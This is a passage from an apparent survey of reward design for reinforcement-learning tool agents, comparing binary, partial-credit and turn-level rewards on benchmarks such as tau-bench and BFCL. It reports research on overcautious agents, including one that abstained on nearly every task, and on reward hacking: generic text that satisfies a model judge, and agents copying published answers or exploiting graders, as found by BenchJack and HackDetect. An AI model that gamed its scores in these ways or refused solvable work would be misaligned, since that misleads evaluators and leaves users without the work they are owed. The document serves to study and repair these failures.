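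After F1 training, the larger model's score on the multi-turn part of BFCL rose from 52.1% to 64.3%, while its average number of steps per subtask stayed at 3.1. Its score on items with a missing function rose from 40.0% to 65.5%, but on items with a missing value it rose only from 46.0% to 48.5%. During training, the agent had no user to ask for a missing value.

### The case for rewarding only success

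*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. Its agent trains on τ-bench tasks and receives 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. Other developers add points for correct formatting, matching tool names or calls that run without errors, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues argue that such composite rewards can discourage trial and error. With a binary reward, an agent gets full credit for any successful route and can't earn anything just by perfecting the syntax of its calls.

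The reward used by Zhao, Wang and colleagues has no term for length, yet episodes didn't grow out of control as they did under recall. The average length rose at first, then settled at 21 to 23 turns, below the limit of 30. One possible reason is that extra calls are riskier in τ-bench, where an agent loses the whole reward if it makes a single wrong change to the database. The training also kept a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

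During training, the agent called three general tools less often: a calculator, a tool for writing down thoughts and a tool for transferring the customer to a human. Zhao, Wang and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency. The reward could also explain the drop in transfers. On a task that requires a booking, transferring the customer earns 0, the same as making the wrong booking, so the agent has no incentive to transfer the customer when it needs help.

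Even a binary reward requires a decision about what counts as success. Zhao, Wang and colleagues dropped τ-bench's requirement that the agent give the customer certain information, because they found that it interfered with learning to use the tools. Their agent therefore earned nothing extra for telling a customer how much money a return would save. An agent that did nothing would still earn full reward on tasks where it should refuse the request, but not on tasks that require a change, so the reward still encourages it to act on those.

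The results show that a binary reward can work, but not that it works better than a composite one. Training raised the largest model's τ-bench retail score from 58.9% to 72.6%, but the model trained on the same 115 retail tasks that the benchmark tests. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, which the agent had not practised, the score rose from 19.3% to 28.3%. Part of that gain only made up for an earlier drop, since the model had scored 24.8% before a previous stage of training on demonstrations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of removing each training stage, but didn't train a matching agent on a composite reward.

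### Rewarding good behaviour when the answer is wrong

An agent learns nothing from a binary reward when every attempt at a task fails. Chen and colleagues found that, without partial credit, all attempts would have received the same score on 38% of their training tasks. Adding points for good behaviour solves this problem but can create another.

Consider the weighted sum

R = 0.5 × success + 0.5 × behaviour,

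where success is 0 or 1 and behaviour is a score from 0 to 1 for tidy formatting and valid calls. Suppose four attempts at a hard task all fail, with behaviour scores of 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.141, so GRPO gives the tidiest failure a value of +1.41. A single correct answer among four attempts would get +1.73 under a binary reward, so training reinforces the tidy failure almost as strongly.

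On tasks the agent can't yet do, it learns only to look competent, and giving behaviour a smaller weight doesn't help. If the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the differences between the rewards shrink tenfold, but so does the standard deviation, so dividing by it still gives the tidiest failure +1.41.

Making the behaviour term conditional on success changes this:

R = success × (0.5 + 0.5 × behaviour)

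All four failures now earn 0 and have no effect on training. When several attempts succeed, the best-behaved one still earns the most. The drawback is that the agent again learns nothing from tasks where every attempt fails.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. He advises making a multi-part reward conditional on correctness once an agent starts exploiting it. He doesn't suggest dropping the other parts, and reports that a search agent collapsed when trained on answer quality alone but did not collapse with a multi-part reward. His evidence comes from small-scale runs on one or a few graphics processors.

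Chen and colleagues combine a conditional term with limited partial credit:

R = E × P if the agent completes the task

R = 0.3 × (share of required actions matched) × P if it doesn't

The efficiency factor E starts at 1 and loses 0.02 for each step after the twelfth, down to a minimum of 0.3. The repetition factor P is 1, 0.5 or 0, and four identical calls reduce it to 0. An agent that finishes in 20 steps without repeating itself earns 0.84, while one that fails after making four of five required actions earns 0.24.

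Without repeated calls, a failed attempt can never earn more than a successful one, because failures earn at most 0.3 and successes at least that much. However, a successful attempt with four identical calls earns 0, less than the failed attempt that earned 0.24. Some failures also still earn more than others, so an agent can learn to copy required actions without finishing the task, although those actions are at least closer to the goal than tidy formatting.

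### How the reward affects search

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares rewarding the final result with rewarding steps along the way. The study trained search agents on 9,000 questions that require combining facts from several documents. Search-R1 rewards only a correct final answer, while GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO also assign credit to individual steps. Each agent could search at most four times per question.

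The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers on five test sets, with the average number of search turns in brackets. Hermes and XML are two formats for writing tool calls.

| Model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5 (1.72) | 47.2 (1.62) | 49.1 (2.99) | 44.6 (2.07) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2 (2.09) | 44.6 (1.58) | 33.8 (2.72) | 41.8 (2.01) |
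| Qwen3-8B, XML | 42.4 (2.13) | 45.4 (1.61) | 42.9 (1.92) | 44.9 (2.08) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, XML | 39.6 (2.11) | 41.2 (1.67) | 38.1 (2.01) | 41.3 (1.88) |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, XML | 45.5 (1.99) | 43.5 (1.61) | 29.7 (1.00) | 40.5 (1.74) |

Rewarding only the answer gave the best accuracy in three of the five settings, but the worst in one. With Qwen3-8B, it ranked first in one format and last in the other, so the conclusion from testing only one format would have depended on which format was chosen.

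The methods had a clearer effect on how often the agents searched. With Qwen3-8B and the Hermes format, IGPO led to nearly twice as many searches as GiGPO. Zhao, Ding and colleagues attribute this to IGPO's credit for information gained at each step, which can outweigh the final result when the answer is wrong. GiGPO gives more credit to actions near the end of an episode, which favours short episodes. But the base model trained with IGPO searched only once per question, so the method alone doesn't determine how often an agent searches.

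The search limit during training affected how often the model searched, even when the reward stayed the same. Qwen3-8B was rewarded only for its answers, regardless of how many searches it made. When trained with a limit of four searches, it averaged 1.72 on the test questions. With a limit of 32, it averaged about eight, and its accuracy was about 5% lower.

A reward for the final answer is also the same whether the agent looked up a fact, remembered it or guessed it. Zhao, Ding and colleagues found that a widely used collection of Wikipedia pages lacked documents needed for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. The agent trained on answers alone still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, and 831 of them correctly every time. The remaining 866 questions, about 10% of the training set, had both right and wrong attempts, so training may have reinforced lucky guesses as if they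 were good searches. Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points across the four methods, more than the differences between the methods.

### The agent that learned to abstain

Developers who want an agent to decline tasks it can't do can reward it for declining. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this with a coding model based on Qwen2.5. In the main version, the model earned 1 for code that passed the tests and 0 for anything else. After training, 62.2% of its responses were wrong solutions.

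A second run also gave a reward of 0.1 for abstaining. The model ended up abstaining on 97.5% of validation tasks, passing 1.5% and giving wrong solutions to 1.0%. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, it abstained every time.

An agent that maximised this reward would attempt any task it had more than a 10% chance of solving, rather than always abstain. The collapsed model earned about 0.11 per task (0.015 from successes and 0.0975 from abstaining). A different solver, trained from the same starting model, passed about 42% of the validation tasks when Agarwal and colleagues forced it to attempt them all, which would have earned roughly 0.42 per task.

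GRPO's scaling probably contributed to the collapse. Agarwal and colleagues compared eight attempts at a time. If one attempt abstains and seven fail, the mean reward is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so abstaining receives (0.1 − 0.0125) / 0.033 ≈ +2.65. A single correct solution among seven failures receives the same value, although its reward is ten times larger. Hard tasks can therefore reinforce abstention as strongly as other tasks reinforce problem-solving. Once all eight attempts abstain, their rewards are identical, so training no longer pushes the model to try again.

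The gap between the rewards for abstaining and failing matters more than the size of the 0.1 reward for abstaining. In another run, Agarwal and colleagues added a second model to look for bugs. Abstaining again earned 0.1, but so did a wrong solution that the second model missed. The second model learned to stop flagging bugs, which removed the advantage of abstaining, and 59.8% of the coding model's responses were still wrong solutions at the end of the run.

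Agarwal and colleagues' most successful version switched between eight sets of rewards during training, depending on how well the two models were doing. It cut wrong solutions to 28.6%. When the researchers forced this solver to attempt the tasks it would have declined, it failed 86% of them, compared with 58% of all tasks, so it had learned to decline the harder ones. It still passed fewer LiveCodeBench problems overall than a model trained with fixed binary rewards. The researchers trained each version only once.

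Chen and colleagues chose not to reward abstention because they feared doing so would encourage agents to stop too soon. Some of their training tasks were impossible because every useful tool was blocked, and the agent was instructed to hand these over to a human. But their main tests covered only solvable tasks, so the results don't show how well the agent learned to recognise impossible ones.

### Keeping caution from becoming refusal

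The best safeguard is to include tasks on which holding back is wrong, and to make it costly there. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, show what can happen without such tasks. Their benchmark, AskBench, removes important details from questions or adds false claims to them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on similar questions, with a model judge assigning these rewards:

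| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2 |
| Asks about none of the recorded gaps | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the gaps | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of the gaps | +1 |
| Gives a correct answer on the last turn | +1 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

The penalty for still asking gives the agent a reason to answer eventually. Accuracy on questions with missing details rose from 33.2% to 61.5%, and the share of answers given only after the agent had resolved every gap rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. But every training question had something wrong with it, so the agent never earned anything for answering a clear question immediately. On a separate set of clear tasks, the share it handled without asking a question fell from 100% to 62.5%. All the published rates for that set are multiples of one eighth, so it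 may have contained only eight tasks.

Another weakness is that the reward for questions, as published, counts the gaps mentioned in the latest question even if the user has already filled them. This may explain why a version trained on false claims asked at least one unnecessary question in 46.3% of its test conversations about false claims. The same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the improvement may reflect what that judge tends to score highly.

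*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a model on a mix of questions, about 70% of which were answerable. On these, the model earned 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for saying "I don't know". On unanswerable questions, it earned 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if it also correctly explained what was missing.

The penalty determines how sure the model should be before it abstains. Let u be the chance that the question is unanswerable, a the chance of a correct answer if it is answerable, k the chance of a correct explanation if it isn't, and λ the size of the penalty. Abstaining has the higher expected reward when

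u(0.3 + 0.7k) > (1 − u)(a + λ).

If a is 0.5 and k is 0.8, the model should abstain when u is above 37% with no penalty, and above 64% with a penalty of 1. Liang and colleagues varied the penalty and also tried training without unanswerable questions:

| Version | Correct when answerable (%) | Abstains when answerable (%) | Abstains when unanswerable (%) | Abstains and explains correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
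| Starting model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| No penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 50.4 |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

Without a penalty, the model abstained on more than a third of the questions it should have answered. A penalty of 1 brought this rate close to its starting level and kept most of the improvement on unanswerable questions. When training included no unanswerable questions, the model almost stopped abstaining, but its accuracy on answerable questions was ten points higher, so caution still substantially reduced accuracy on those questions.

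Splitting the credit helped less than the mix of questions did. When Liang and colleagues removed the reward for a correct explanation, the share of unanswerable questions with a correct explanation fell from 55.1% to 50.2%. Much of the model's skill at explaining came from earlier training on worked examples; without that training, the share was only 8.5%. These experiments used single questions without tools, where abstaining ends the task, so they didn't test whether the same rewards would teach an agent to stop before making a harmful change.

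## What agents learn when each turn is rewarded

Suppose an airline agent fails after ten turns. It found the right customer and reservation and read the fare rules correctly, but cancelled the wrong booking on turn six and spent the last four turns confirming its mistake. With a single reward for the episode, GRPO discourages all ten turns equally, including the five good ones. Credit assignment is the problem of working out what each turn contributed.

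GRPO can solve this problem by averaging over many episodes. Correct lookups also occur in successful episodes, where training reinforces them, while wrong cancellations occur mainly in failed ones. But longer episodes require more of them to average over. Turn-level rewards are meant to speed up learning by scoring the steps directly.

### Computing an advantage for each turn

GRPO assigns each attempt a value A_i, called its advantage. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025) calculate a separate advantage for each turn of a simple agent that searches Wikipedia once and then answers a question. The turn-level reward R^T is 0.2 for a working search plus 0.5 if the correct answer appears in the results. The outcome reward R^O depends on the final answer and its format. Applying GRPO's formula to each reward separately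 gives two advantages, A_i^T and A_i^O.

The two turns then receive

search turn: A_i^T + λA_i^O

answer turn: A_i^O

where λ sets how much the final result counts towards the search. If an agent searches well but answers wrongly, training can reinforce the search and discourage the answer. Adding the two rewards together first would give both turns the same advantage.

Zeng and colleagues compared these approaches on the same starting model. Their published scores imply these rates:

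| Training | Search worked (%) | Answer in search results (%) | Exactly correct final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 19 | 5 |
| Outcome reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both rewards added together | 100 | 74 | 33 |
| Separate advantage for each turn | 100 | 79 | 50 |

The last two agents found the answer about equally often, so most of the difference between them came from the answer turn. One likely reason is that adding the rewards together reinforced some wrong answers because they came after good searches.

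Zeng and colleagues trained an agent on outcomes alone, without a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The agent stopped searching and did worse than the untrained model. Its formatting also broke down, which suggests that training had collapsed. Search-R1 learned well from final answers alone, so this result is weak evidence against outcome rewards in general.

For longer episodes, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, give a more general formula. The advantage of turn k in attempt i is

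A_{i,k} = A^I_{i,k} + A^I_{i,k+1} + … + A^I_{i,last} + A^O_i

Here A^I_{i,l} compares the reward for turn l with the rewards the other attempts earned on the same turn. Turn k gets credit for later turns as well as its own, because an early lookup may make a later booking possible.

### How a reward for lookups can reinforce a failure

Suppose a designer gives a reward of 0.3 for every lookup and nothing for any other turn. An agent makes four attempts at the flight task, each five turns long and starting with the same two lookups. In three attempts, the agent then explains the rules, cancels the ticket and books a flight, but it books the right flight in only one of them. In the fourth, it spends the last three turns on harmless lookups and never books anything.

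On each of those last three turns, one attempt earns 0.3 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.075 and the standard deviation is 0.13, so the lookup receives +1.73 and each other action −0.58. The outcome adds +1.73 to every turn of the successful attempt and −0.58 to every turn of the failures. The formula gives these totals:

| Turn | Successful attempt | Wrong flight | Only lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
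| 1 to 3 | 0 | −2.31 | +4.62 |
| 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +2.89 |
| 5 | +1.15 | −1.15 | +1.15 |

Training would more strongly reinforce the attempt that only looked things up than the one that served the customer. As with the reward for tidy formatting, making the lookup reward smaller wouldn't change these values. If lookups earned nothing, though, every turn of the successful attempt would receive +1.73 and every turn of the failed attempts −0.58.

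### Calibrating turn rewards on airline tasks

Modecrua and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the original τ-bench airline tasks and tested them on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, with four attempts at each task. They say the two sets of tasks don't overlap, but they don't show a comparison.

Under the initial turn rewards, an action earned 1 if it exactly matched the reference solution, 0.5 to 0.99 if it partially matched, and 0.3 if it was a lookup. Training with these rewards lowered the larger model's pass rate on test episodes from 58% to 54%, while training on the outcome alone raised it to 68%.

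The turn rewards themselves may explain only about four of the 14 points in the gap. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the gap to a lower learning rate, which makes each update change the model less. They attribute 25% to training signal on turns that made no difference to success, and 5% to advantages that pointed in the wrong direction.

The direction error was the opposite of the one in the example above. The agent made similar lookups in most attempts, so the rewards for lookups largely cancelled out within each group. A lookup's average advantage was +0.05 from the turn rewards but −0.65 once the outcome was included. Training therefore discouraged lookups that the agent needed, even though each one earned 0.3. Training on the outcome reward alone also discourages useful lookups in failed attempts, which may be why this error accounts for so little of the gap.

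To fix the rewards, Modecrua and colleagues introduced iterative reward calibration:

1. Collect attempts and sort their turns into categories, such as lookups and errors.
2. Measure the correlation between the presence of each category and the success of the attempt.
3. Make the reward proportional to that correlation, or zero if the correlation is too weak.
4. Calculate the resulting advantages, check that each category is pushed in the intended direction, and repeat if necessary.

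They analysed 5,952 attempts and found two or three rounds sufficient. The table shows the measured frequencies and the resulting changes.

| Type of turn | Successful attempts (%) | Failed attempts (%) | Initial reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reference action | 68.4 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial match | 54.2 | 45.8 | 0.5 to 0.99 | Unchanged |
| Lookup | 50.1 | 50.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other change to the data | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
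| Error | 12.0 | 88.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Lookups ended up with no reward because they were equally common in successful and failed attempts. If the agent looks up the reservation in every attempt, the lookup can't be used to tell good attempts from bad ones, however necessary it is. A useful lookup still gets credit through the later actions it makes possible. If the agent began skipping lookups and failing as a result, the correlation between lookups and success would rise, and another round of calibration could restore the reward.

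The calibration still involved judgement. Errors and unlisted changes both carry a penalty of 0.1, even though errors separated failures from successes far better. Modecrua and colleagues count a transfer to a human as a change to the data, so the new rewards penalise an agent for transferring a customer when the reference solution doesn't include a transfer. Actions that exactly match the reference solution predict success partly because τ-bench uses the same actions to define success.

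They also changed how the rewards combine:

A_{i,k} = N(r_{i,k} + γr_{i,k+1} + γ²r_{i,k+2} + … + γ^{K−k}o_i) + λA^O_i

N is the comparison with the group, r is a turn's reward, o_i is the outcome and K is the number of turns. With γ = 0.9, each reward loses 10% of its value for every turn that separates it from the action, so an outcome ten turns away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its full value. The last term, with λ = 0.3, adds back a weaker version of the usual outcome advantage. In a simulation on the recorded attempts, this formula removed both direction errors that the earlier one had produced.

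| Training | Smaller model, pass rate (%) | Larger model, pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 58.0 |
| Outcome only | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| Initial turn rewards | 57.3 | 54.0 |
| Calibrated turn rewards | 66.7 | 69.5 |

The calibrated rewards clearly did better than the initial ones, but they beat the outcome reward alone by only 2.1 points for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger one, and 1.5 points is just three of the 200 test episodes. The 66.7% is also the top of a range that starts at 59.1%, and another run with the calibrated rewards and a higher learning rate scored 62.0%, below the untrained model. The larger model's consistency improved more, with the share of tasks it passed four times out of four rising from 44% to 53%. The study provides stronger evidence that careless turn rewards can do harm than that calibrated ones beat a plain outcome reward.

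### When more frequent rewards help

Stronger evidence for turn-level rewards comes from search questions that require several connected facts. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*, built a search system in which one model plays five roles, including searching, summarising results and writing the answer. During training, it writes a provisional answer after every turn. The reward for the turn is the improvement in that answer:

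r_t = F1(answer after turn t) − F1(answer after turn t − 1)

Each turn's reward is the change in F1, which here measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one. If one turn raises F1 from 0.2 to 0.6, it earns 0.4, and if the next leaves F1 at 0.6, it earns 0. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final F1 minus the initial F1, so useless searches don't add to the total.

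When Chen, Yan and colleagues replaced the turn-level rewards with a single reward for the final answer, average F1 fell from 43.7 to 28.5 on multi-step questions and from 58.6 to 54.7 on questions that need only one fact. This fits the idea that credit assignment matters more in longer episodes. However, the change also made all five roles share one score, which makes credit harder to assign than it would be for a single agent. Zhao, Ding and colleagues, whose agents could search at most four times, found no consistent advantage for step-level credit.

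*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) varied how often rewards arrived in TextWorld, a text adventure in which an agent explores rooms and handles objects. The study trained agents with PPO, which also trains a second network to predict future reward, and with RLOO, which compares each attempt with the others in its group. Before training, the model succeeded on 29% of the tasks.

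| Average steps per reward | Success with PPO (%) | Success with RLOO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 | 41 | 35 |
| 2.89 | 29 | 55 |
| 1.17 | 58 | 55 |

Agents trained with the most frequent rewards did better than those trained with the least frequent ones under both training methods. But with PPO, agents rewarded at the intermediate frequency did no better than the untrained model, so adding rewards doesn't reliably help. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that reward frequency has to suit the training method, and warn that badly designed rewards for intermediate steps can mislead the agent.

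In both studies, the reward tracked progress towards the goal. The search system earned more only when its answer improved, and TextWorld's rewards came from the game's own scoring. A reward for making lookups does not track progress, because an agent can make any number of them without getting closer to a correct booking. Turn-level rewards are therefore most promising when episodes are long, the final result gives too little information and the designer can measure progress directly. When a group already contains both successes and failures, the outcome alone may be enough, as it nearly was on the airline tasks.

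### Partial credit when every attempt fails

When all attempts at a task fail, the outcome doesn't distinguish between them. In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) explain that this can happen more often after a model has trained on ideal demonstrations, because its attempts become nearly identical. Partial credit restores some differences between their scores.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, trained customer-service agents with eight attempts per task. A success earns 1, and a failure earns

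0.3 × (share of the agent's reference actions that it performed)

before small penalties for repeated calls, malformed calls and excessive length. Suppose all eight attempts fail, and only one performs any reference action, making one of the required four. It earns 0.075 and the others earn 0. Ordinary GRPO would give it +2.65, as much as a lone success, just as it did when one attempt in eight abstained.

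To avoid this, Wang, Lu and colleagues subtract the group's mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. The partly correct failure then receives +0.066, while the lone success would receive +0.875. The agent can still learn from the failure, but about 13 times less strongly than from the success. Leaving out the division also limits the effect of the penalties. With it, a 0.02 penalty for one repeated call could dominate the training signal from a group whose attempts were otherwise equally bad.

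Partial credit can still favour a more harmful failure over a less harmful one. If the flight task requires a cancellation and a new booking, an agent that cancels the ticket and then books the wrong flight earns 0.15, while one that stops before cancelling earns 0, even though the customer still has a seat. A list of reference actions doesn't show which of them are safe to carry out without the rest.

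How much partial credit can matter depends on how often every attempt in a group fails. With ordinary training tasks, this happened in 22.2% of groups in the banking domain, 11.8% in airline and 2.4% in retail. In airline, all eight attempts succeeded in 45.3% of groups, and partial credit for failures can't add anything in those groups.

SENTINEL also changes the tasks to produce more groups with mixed results. In one banking task, a customer wants to unlock a debit card, but the agent should close it and order a replacement. The agent kept failing because it wrongly said that express delivery and a premium design were free. The easier version asks only for the replacement card, so the agent can practise that step. When the agent masters a task, the system makes a harder version.

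With this method, the share of mixed groups in airline rose from 43.0% to 56.7%, and the test pass rate rose from 76.2% to 81.2%. In banking, the larger model's pass rate rose from 55.8% to 60.8%. The pass rates come from each agent's best checkpoint on test sets of 20 airline and 40 banking tasks, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. The new method and the comparison used the same partial credit, so the gains reflect better-matched tasks rather than partial credit.

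Zhong and colleagues create variety in another way. They first train the model on good and bad trajectories, each labelled with a marker for high or low reward. During reinforcement learning, they put different markers in the prompts for a group, so that some prompts call for good trajectories and others for bad ones. With the same prepared Qwen2.5-7B model as the starting point, this raised accuracy on multi-turn BFCL tasks from 73.75% to 85%. For a Llama model, the gain was only 2.5 points. The reward was still 0 or 1, so training can get past uninformative groups without giving credit for unfinished work.

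### When a model judges each step

Some steps have no reference action to compare with, so developers use another model to score them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *VAGEN* for agents that act on images. Their tasks include Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. On each turn, the agent describes the current position, chooses a move and predicts the next position. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, compares the description and the prediction with the true positions, and the agent earns up to 0.5 for each. The agent is also rewarded for correct formatting and completing the task.

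VAGEN calculates turn-level advantages with a second network, which estimates V_t, the reward still to come at turn t:

δ_t = r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

A_t = δ_t + γλA_{t+1}

A positive δ_t means the turn went better than the network predicted. The second line passes part of the credit for later turns back to earlier ones. The parameters γ and λ, each between 0 and 1, set how much is passed back. Another calculation spreads each turn's advantage over the words in it.

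In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, using both the judge's rewards and the turn-level advantages raised the average score across five tasks from 0.76 to 0.82, and success on Sokoban from 0.61 to 0.79. Either addition alone helped less consistently.

However, some agents learned to write generic text that satisfied the judge without showing much understanding of the current position. The problem was most noticeable in agents trained with the turn-level advantages, which made them better at producing whatever the judge rewarded. The judge's instructions allowed this. In Sokoban, a description needed only one correct relationship between objects, such as the box being left of the target. The judge also had to accept any prediction if the box and target ended up in the same place.

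Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe this behaviour in case studies but don't say how often it occurred. Training made the agents better at the tasks despite the generic text. But because of this behaviour, a rising score from the judge is poor evidence that an agent's descriptions are improving.

They made the reward harder to exploit in two ways:

- **Structured scoring.** A model converts the agent's text into a list of objects and positions, and a program compares the list with the true one. The program uses an F1 score, so a vague description that leaves out most objects earns less.
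- **A penalty for repeated mistakes.** The software keeps track of the agent's most common sentences. In Sokoban, the agent loses 0.1 if it reuses one of them and its F1 score is below 0.7. Repeating a correct description carries no penalty.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a similar weakness in agents that run computer commands. One of its rewards depends partly on a model's judgement of whether the agent repeatedly tried to fix a problem and tested the result. An agent can mislead the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything. The remedy is an extra score for each tool call, which is −1 if a program detects a suspect pattern, such as consecutive repetition or a command that does nothing, and 0 otherwise.

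Because this score is never positive, an agent can't build up reward by making calls that pass the check. But it can avoid penalties by making fewer calls, much as ASTRA's agent did when it was rewarded for precision. So the penalties need to be combined with a reward for finishing the task. They also apply only to the patterns the designers thought to list.

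## Raising the score without doing the task

The VAGEN agents that satisfied their judge with generic text were reward hacking during training. Agents also reward hack during evaluations, which can make them look more capable than they are.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a chain: the benchmark exposes a shortcut, the agent exploits it, and the score then misleads people about the agent's ability. A suspicious action alone doesn't complete the chain. The score isn't inflated if an agent opens a file of hidden answers but doesn't use them, or if it copies the answers but the grader gives it no credit.

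One case comes from the benchmark AutoLab. The agent had to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. According to the task description, the best design was public and used 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that design and received full marks, with no sign that it had searched for one of its own.

It's debatable whether this was cheating, since the network worked and the agent used a fact that the task had pointed out. In a 2025 account of cheating in agent evaluations, NIST, the US government's standards institute, judges such cases by the evaluator's intent. For measurement, it doesn't matter whether the agent broke an explicit rule or understood that the solution was unwelcome. The score is misleading if AutoLab's designers wanted to know whether agents can discover good networks, but not if they only wanted a good network.

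NIST treats an agent's willingness to go against the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue that matters for real-world use. It also points out that loopholes make comparisons unfair by penalising models that attempt the task as intended.

### Where the shortcuts come from

Shao and colleagues sort shortcuts by the part of the benchmark that exposes them, and suggest a repair for each:

| Source | What the agent can reach | Repair |
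|---|---|---|
| Answer source | A published solution to the task | Remove details that identify the source |
| Hidden state | Test files or data that should be out of reach | Store them somewhere separate from the agent |
| Generation mechanism | A pattern in how software creates the tasks | Hide or vary the settings |
| Interaction feedback | Scores or messages that gradually reveal the target | Limit the feedback |
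| Evaluation pipeline | A weakness in the grading software | Validate submissions, reset the system between runs and attack the grader before release |

Many of the actions that can let an agent bypass a task are also ordinary parts of programming, such as searching the web, reading files and storing results for later use. For example, repairing software involves reading the project's files, but reading a copy of the reference fix changes what the test measures.

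In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in benchmark code before any agent attempted the tasks. Their program, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, search for known types of flaw, and build an exploit that scores as highly as possible without solving any task. The exploit must run the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation.

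BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks that Wang, Li and colleagues audited, and near-perfect scores on nine of them. It also found 219 separate flaws. Some match entries in the table above, such as answers stored within the agent's reach. Others include model judges that follow instructions hidden in an answer, and graders that rely on output the agent can alter. SWE-bench has this last flaw. Its tests run in an environment that the agent's patch can change, so a patch can alter the reported results as well as the program.

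These results show that the benchmarks can be abused, but not how often agents abuse them. BenchJack studies the source code to break the benchmark, whereas an agent in a normal evaluation is supposed to be fixing a bug. Wang, Li and colleagues cite one case with a measurable effect, in which the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench but got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project's recorded history. Excluding those answers would lower the score to about 61%, though the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

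BenchJack can also help repair benchmarks. Wang, Li and colleagues alternated between attacking four benchmarks and patching them, which cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. WebArena and OSWorld had no exploitable tasks left after at most three rounds. The researchers chose benchmarks without fatal design flaws for this test, and a better attacker might still find exploits that BenchJack missed.

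### An audit of 2,385 recorded runs

To find out what agents had done in practice, Shao and colleagues built HackDetect, which examines runs after they finish. It works in three stages:

1. Software reconstructs the task's rules and picks out events worth checking, such as an agent reading a private file.
2. A model judge, normally GPT-5.5, examines each event. It decides whether the benchmark exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it and whether the grader gave credit for the result. The judge can open other files from the run but can't execute commands or change the score.
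3. Software checks the judge's citations against the recorded actions, the submitted work and the grader's output.

Shao and colleagues applied HackDetect to 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks. Their published counts add up to 431 flagged trajectories, or 18%, and 331 of these come from one benchmark, Frontier Science. Agents there mostly found the scientific paper behind a question and copied its solution instead of deriving the answer. HackDetect flagged 67.0% of the Frontier Science trajectories and 66.7% of those from AutoLab, but no more than 21.7% of those from any other benchmark.

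The 18% comes partly from selected runs, so it does not estimate how often agents exploit benchmarks in general. For five of the benchmarks, Shao and colleagues examined only runs that already looked suspicious. For Frontier Science, they examined only the runs that passed, 494 out of 960, and the 331 positive cases amount to about 34% of all 960 attempts. Five sets had no positive cases, but four of those were internal tests. Keeping tasks private may well stop agents from finding the answers, but outsiders then cannot check the result.

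Shao and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 53 Frontier Science trajectories. The judge found 29 of the 38 cases in which the agent had copied the source, and wrongly flagged two others. Its precision was 0.94 and its recall 0.76, which suggests that the audit undercounted copying. On a second set of 21 trajectories, the judge matched every human label and did not flag agents that had read a hidden file without using it.

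### Measuring the inflation

The judge doesn't estimate how much a shortcut raised the score. Shao and colleagues calculate that separately, as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it.

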